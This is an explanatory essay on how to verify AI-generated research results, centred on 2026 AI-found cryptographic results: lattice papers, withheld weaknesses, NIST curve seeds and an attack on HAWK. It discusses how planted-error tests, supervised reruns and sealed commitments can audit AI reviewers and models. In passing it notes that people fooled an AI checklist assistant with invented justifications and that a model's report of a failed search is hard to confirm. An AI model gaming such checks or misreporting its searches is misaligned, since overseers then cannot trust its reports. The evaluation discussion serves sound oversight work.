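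An auditor can plant errors to test whether two checkers share a blind spot. Suppose the auditor slips 100 manuscripts with known mistakes in among the real submissions, and each checker misses 10 of them. If the checkers were independent, they would have about one miss in common, and the chance of five or more would be only about 1 in 1,500. Five shared misses would therefore be good evidence of a common blind spot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for exam questions. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. Applied to missed flaws, this measure is about 5% for the independent checkers and 47% for the ones that repeat each other.

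The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. A flipped sign is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, but a plausible step that fails only in a rare case is hard to invent. An AI model that writes the mistakes may leave out the kinds that models miss. A model being tested might also recognise a famous paper and spot the changed line from memory. Real errors that people discovered after the model's training ended avoid both problems, so the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or repaired in October would make good test material for models trained before then. The auditor should also include some unaltered manuscripts, to identify checkers that find every planted mistake only because they object to everything.

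False alarms become a serious problem as more checkers are added. If three independent checkers each object to 20% of sound papers, 49% of sound papers will receive at least one objection. Deciding by vote reduces false alarms, but it can also overrule the one checker that is right, as happened with Colombian law.

Asking AI reviewers for evidence deals with this better than having them vote. A reviewer that reports a false inequality should supply numbers that break it, and one that reports a faulty program should supply a test that the program fails. In the faulty algebra proof that Bastounis and colleagues used, anyone can put x = 0 into both expressions and see that they differ. A single correct objection is then enough, and nobody has to trust the reviewer or poll other models. Written explanations are a poor substitute. You and colleagues cite an experiment at a 2024 conference in which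 authors could satisfy an AI checklist assistant with invented justifications.

Requiring reviewers to demonstrate the errors they report, for example with a counterexample, has two limits. Some valid criticisms can't be demonstrated briefly, such as that an experiment used a weak comparison or that someone had the idea decades earlier. The requirement also removes false alarms but does not reveal errors the reviewer missed. A reviewer who finds no errors can still list the steps they recalculated and the cases they tried, so that the next reader can see what remains unchecked. Machine-checked proofs in Lean provide the most complete coverage because every step is checked.

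People should make the final decision, particularly about importance, where the AI evidence is worst. But a person who reads only the AI's summary will miss whatever the AI missed, so people would do better to start reading manuscripts before they see the AI reviews. They would also do better to choose manuscripts that other results depend on than to spot-check at random. If 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are flawed and the two repeating checkers screen them all without raising false alarms, about three flawed manuscripts get through along with 950 sound ones. A person picking at random would have to read roughly 300 manuscripts to find one that is flawed.

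## Results that outsiders cannot see or rerun

AI reviewers, like human ones, need something to read. In 2026, AI companies announced several results without releasing the models that produced them, and in one case they withheld the result too. The clearest examples come from cryptography, where publishing a discovery can help criminals and spies as well as reviewers.

Public-key cryptography protects messages and signatures with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, so people trust these systems because decades of attacks have failed. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted replacements,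 including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both of these post-quantum systems rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### The lattice papers and their reviewers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an unreleased Claude model, with machine-checked proofs in Lean. The main paper describes a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, published its verdict the same day. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), several members had received the results on 16 November, two weeks earlier.

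CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Chris Peikert of Michigan. Another member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The people who know a system best often have a stake in it, so it helps that an outsider, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits, reached the same main conclusion a day later. Ryan (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break the standards.

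Both standards use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient but may also help an attacker. A number n measures the size of each structured block. The cost of older attacks grows exponentially with n. The cost of the new one grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower, provided the number of blocks stays fixed. A slower-growing cost can still be enormous at the sizes people use, as this example with invented constants shows:

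| Block size n | Steps if the cost is 2ⁿ | Steps if the cost is n^(16 log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get extra security by using more blocks. The panel used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. It found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

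CIRG left open whether a better version of the attack could threaten real systems, and it expects improvements soon. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, to consider combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to design their systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan had expected it to take weeks or months to work out the consequences for the standards. NIST's confidence is reasonable for the attack as published, but NIST could not have determined in three days how much others will improve the attack.

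People still had plenty of work to do after the Lean proofs. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo warns that the proofs do not establish every claim in the papers, and links to a list of departures that Anthropic published with them. Lean also did not check any estimate of the computing resources an attack on ML-KEM would need. The panel supplied that estimate, and other cryptographers can dispute it because they have the papers.

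### A weakness that nobody outside may examine

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, US officials asked people to act on discoveries they could not see. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

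In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries are separate from those in the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

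Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the NSA's wording. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the agency had told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common on the web, but still allowed a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA, so the new advisory might have looked the same without any new attack.

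People who knew more did little to clarify matters. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was "broken" (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), but cryptographers use that word whenever an attack takes less computation than it should, even if nobody could run it.

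There are decent reasons to believe the companies. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists, though they may have relied on the companies' own account. Anthropic and OpenAI are also bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expense they would probably avoid if they doubted the claim. But outsiders don't know whether the two companies found the same weakness, so this may not be a replication.

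A bank or hospital still has to decide whether to hurry. If hurrying costs an extra $1 million and a successful attack would cost $50 million, hurrying is worthwhile once it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the attack. Most organizations will need to switch eventually because of quantum computers, so Hurst is right that they don't have to settle the argument about the advisory first. But secrecy makes the switch harder to plan. Valsorda thinks RSA or the larger curve might do as a stopgap, but only people who know the attack can say whether that is safe. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can also knock out important systems.

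### The argument over secrecy

The best reason to withhold an attack is that the information needed to check it would also let a criminal use it. Replacing the affected systems takes years, and publishing the method before then would expose them. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect the messages they have already copied.

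*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that decades of open scrutiny made cryptography strong. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Her argument can be judged on its merits, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

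Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. A pause might delay an attack if these two companies are far ahead of everyone else, but defenders would also lose that lead. Goldwasser has the stronger case in this dispute because the weaknesses exist whether or not friendly researchers look for them.

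Soghoian also objects to how the government has handled the disclosure. Outside experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. That has left the NSA as the most useful public source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes gossip that spread despite the secrecy, including weeks of vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. Soghoian would rather have independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk, with NIST speaking for the government.

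### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some distrust of the NSA goes back to a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The NSA had supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to generate the curves (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Hashing a seed gives a constant in the curve's equation, so nobody could choose the constant directly. But the agency could have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

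In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. An ordinary random number generator had produced them, using the clock for its starting value. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. He didn't need the model to do this, because anyone can start the generator from the right value and check whether it produces the seeds.

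Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would almost never reproduce one. Somebody who tried a million different generators, starting each from every second of a decade, would have less than one chance in 10³³ of matching a particular seed by luck. It therefore doesn't matter how many explanations Claude tried first. The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. There are far fewer clock values than possible seeds, so anyone looking for a weak curve would have had far fewer curves to search.

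P-256 is one of these curves. If Valsorda is right about the NSA's December advisory, P-256 is weak for a reason unrelated to its seed, because the same doubt applies to 256-bit curves that the NSA did not generate.

### Seeing a result and rerunning the model

Mathematicians accepted Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by checking the argument, without having to reproduce how he found it. Outsiders can likewise check an AI result that comes with a certificate, without access to the system that produced it.

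Outsiders can also verify an attack on a cryptographic system by running it. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours to develop and verify it. Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. A skeptic can generate a new HAWK-256 key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the secret.

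| Claim | What outsiders have | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the seeds | The generator and its starting value | Run it and compare |
| Attack on HAWK-256 | The attack | Try it on a fresh key |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Papers and Lean proofs | Run Lean, read the papers and estimate the cost |
| No better attack found on other lattice systems | Anthropic's word | They would need the model or its logs |
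| Weaknesses in current cryptography | A statement without details | They can't at present |

Access to the model matters most when a company reports that a search found nothing. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG cited these failures, along with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. How much the failures add depends on how good the search was. If a system has a 10% chance of containing a weakness, and the model would find it 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9%. The panel therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

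Claims about the model itself have the same problem. Anyone can confirm where the seeds came from, but they have to take Anthropic's word for the half hour. Outsiders also can't tell whether an answer was in a private model's training data, which is what the Copenhagen biologists wanted to know about the phage enzymes. If a model gives predictions without a derivation, outsiders can test the ones its owner publishes but can't try their own cases to find where it fails.

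### Panels, sealed commitments and supervised reruns

When a finding is too dangerous to publish, the most obvious option is to have a confidential panel review it. CIRG's review of the lattice papers is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier case because everybody else could read the papers on the day the panel reported. With a secret finding, the public would have to rely on the panel's word. People would need to know who chose the members, what they saw, how long they had and whether they could publish a dissent. A panel that only heard a company's presentation would share any error in it.

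Sometimes a panel can test a secret attack without learning how it works. The members generate a new key that is too large for known methods to break and give the company only the public half. If the company returns the private half, it has a working attack. This test can't check an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be an important discovery even though nobody could run it. For such an attack, the company could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, a technique from the 1980s that convinces others that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The company could then show that it has a valid machine-checked proof without handing the proof over. Either test would reveal which system is weak, so for now it would have to be done in private.

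A sealed commitment fixes the date and wording of a claim without revealing it. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. A company can do the same by depositing a hash of its finding with an outside archive, as a laboratory could with its instrument files. The sealed document should include a long random string, because otherwise outsiders could hash likely sentences, such as "P-256 is broken", until one matched. When the company publishes, the deposit would show how long it had known of a weakness, which matters when the public has had to wait. The seal does not prove that the claim is true, and a company could deposit a hundred guesses and open only the correct one. To prevent this, the archive should number every deposit and set a date for opening it.

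In a supervised rerun, outsiders choose the question and watch the company run its model on its own computers. The company can keep the model private, but it should deposit a hash of the model file beforehand so that nobody can swap in another version undetected. It should also clear any stored notes from the original run and let the outsiders keep a full log.

Supervised reruns would be especially useful for checking reports that a search found nothing. The observers could give the model several cryptographic systems, some with weaknesses that experts have discovered but not published, and count how many of those weaknesses it finds. This would estimate the model's success rate, which is needed for the calculation about unstructured lattices. The estimate would not cover kinds of weakness that nobody has thought of.
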